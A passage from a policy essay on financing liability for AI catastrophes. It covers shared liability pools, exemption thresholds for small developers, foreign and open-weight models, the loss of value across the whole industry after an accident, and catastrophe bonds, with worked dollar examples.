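A company with little money could go bankrupt because of an accident it had nothing to do with. If D were worth only $60 billion, it could not pay its $100 billion share, and the missing $40 billion would fall on B and C or on the victims. A start-up would also find it harder to raise money if investors thought the company might have to pay for a disaster at OpenAI. The big companies might not mind if start-ups struggled. In nuclear power, Devanney complains that the largest utilities control INPO and are not inclined to welcome new competitors.

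A liability pool could exempt small developers by setting a size threshold. The Future of Life Institute's bill, for example, applies only to companies that have used more than about 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, which excludes most start-ups. However, developers just below the threshold would pay nothing into the pool, and some of them might still be dangerous.

Liability is harder to divide when developers are foreign or publish their models' weights. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points out that harm from AI crosses the national borders where liability law stops. If a company in South-East Asia builds a faulty medical chatbot on an American open model, it is unclear whether the American developer owes anything. An American pool would face the reverse problem with Chinese models. If it covered accidents caused by those models, its members would pay for companies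 they could neither inspect nor influence. If it didn't, the victims would go uncompensated, and the Chinese developers would have lower costs than the pool's members.

The model bill would hold developers of open-weight models liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, even if someone else had modified the model. It would also apply to foreign developers whose models people in the state could use, but if a state court ordered a company in Hangzhou to pay, the company might never do so. Peer pressure is also weaker for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

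### When every developer loses value at once

A liability pool works best when one member's losses do not make the others poorer. But a catastrophe at one AI developer could frighten customers and investors away from all of them. Taylor and Wolak note that several European countries decided to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster in Japan.

Suppose B, C and D are worth $500 billion, $300 billion and $150 billion before A's accident, and half as much the day after. Together they owe $600 billion but have only $475 billion. The victims receive $125 billion less than they are owed, and the country loses all four developers, three of which did nothing wrong. If B, C and D expect this, the pool makes them more cautious, but by less than the earlier figures suggest, because the accident would have cost them $475 billion even without the pool.

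Collecting the money beforehand and investing it outside the AI industry would help. The FDIC keeps a fund of this kind, while Price-Anderson's second layer collects the money only after an accident. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance, which is held in safe assets. The developer pays them a regular return, and they lose some or all of their money if a catastrophe occurs. To replace the pool in the example, investors would have to set aside $600 billion. At a 1% yearly risk, they would expect to lose $6 billion a year, so A would have to pay them more than $6 billion a year on top of what the safe assets earned.
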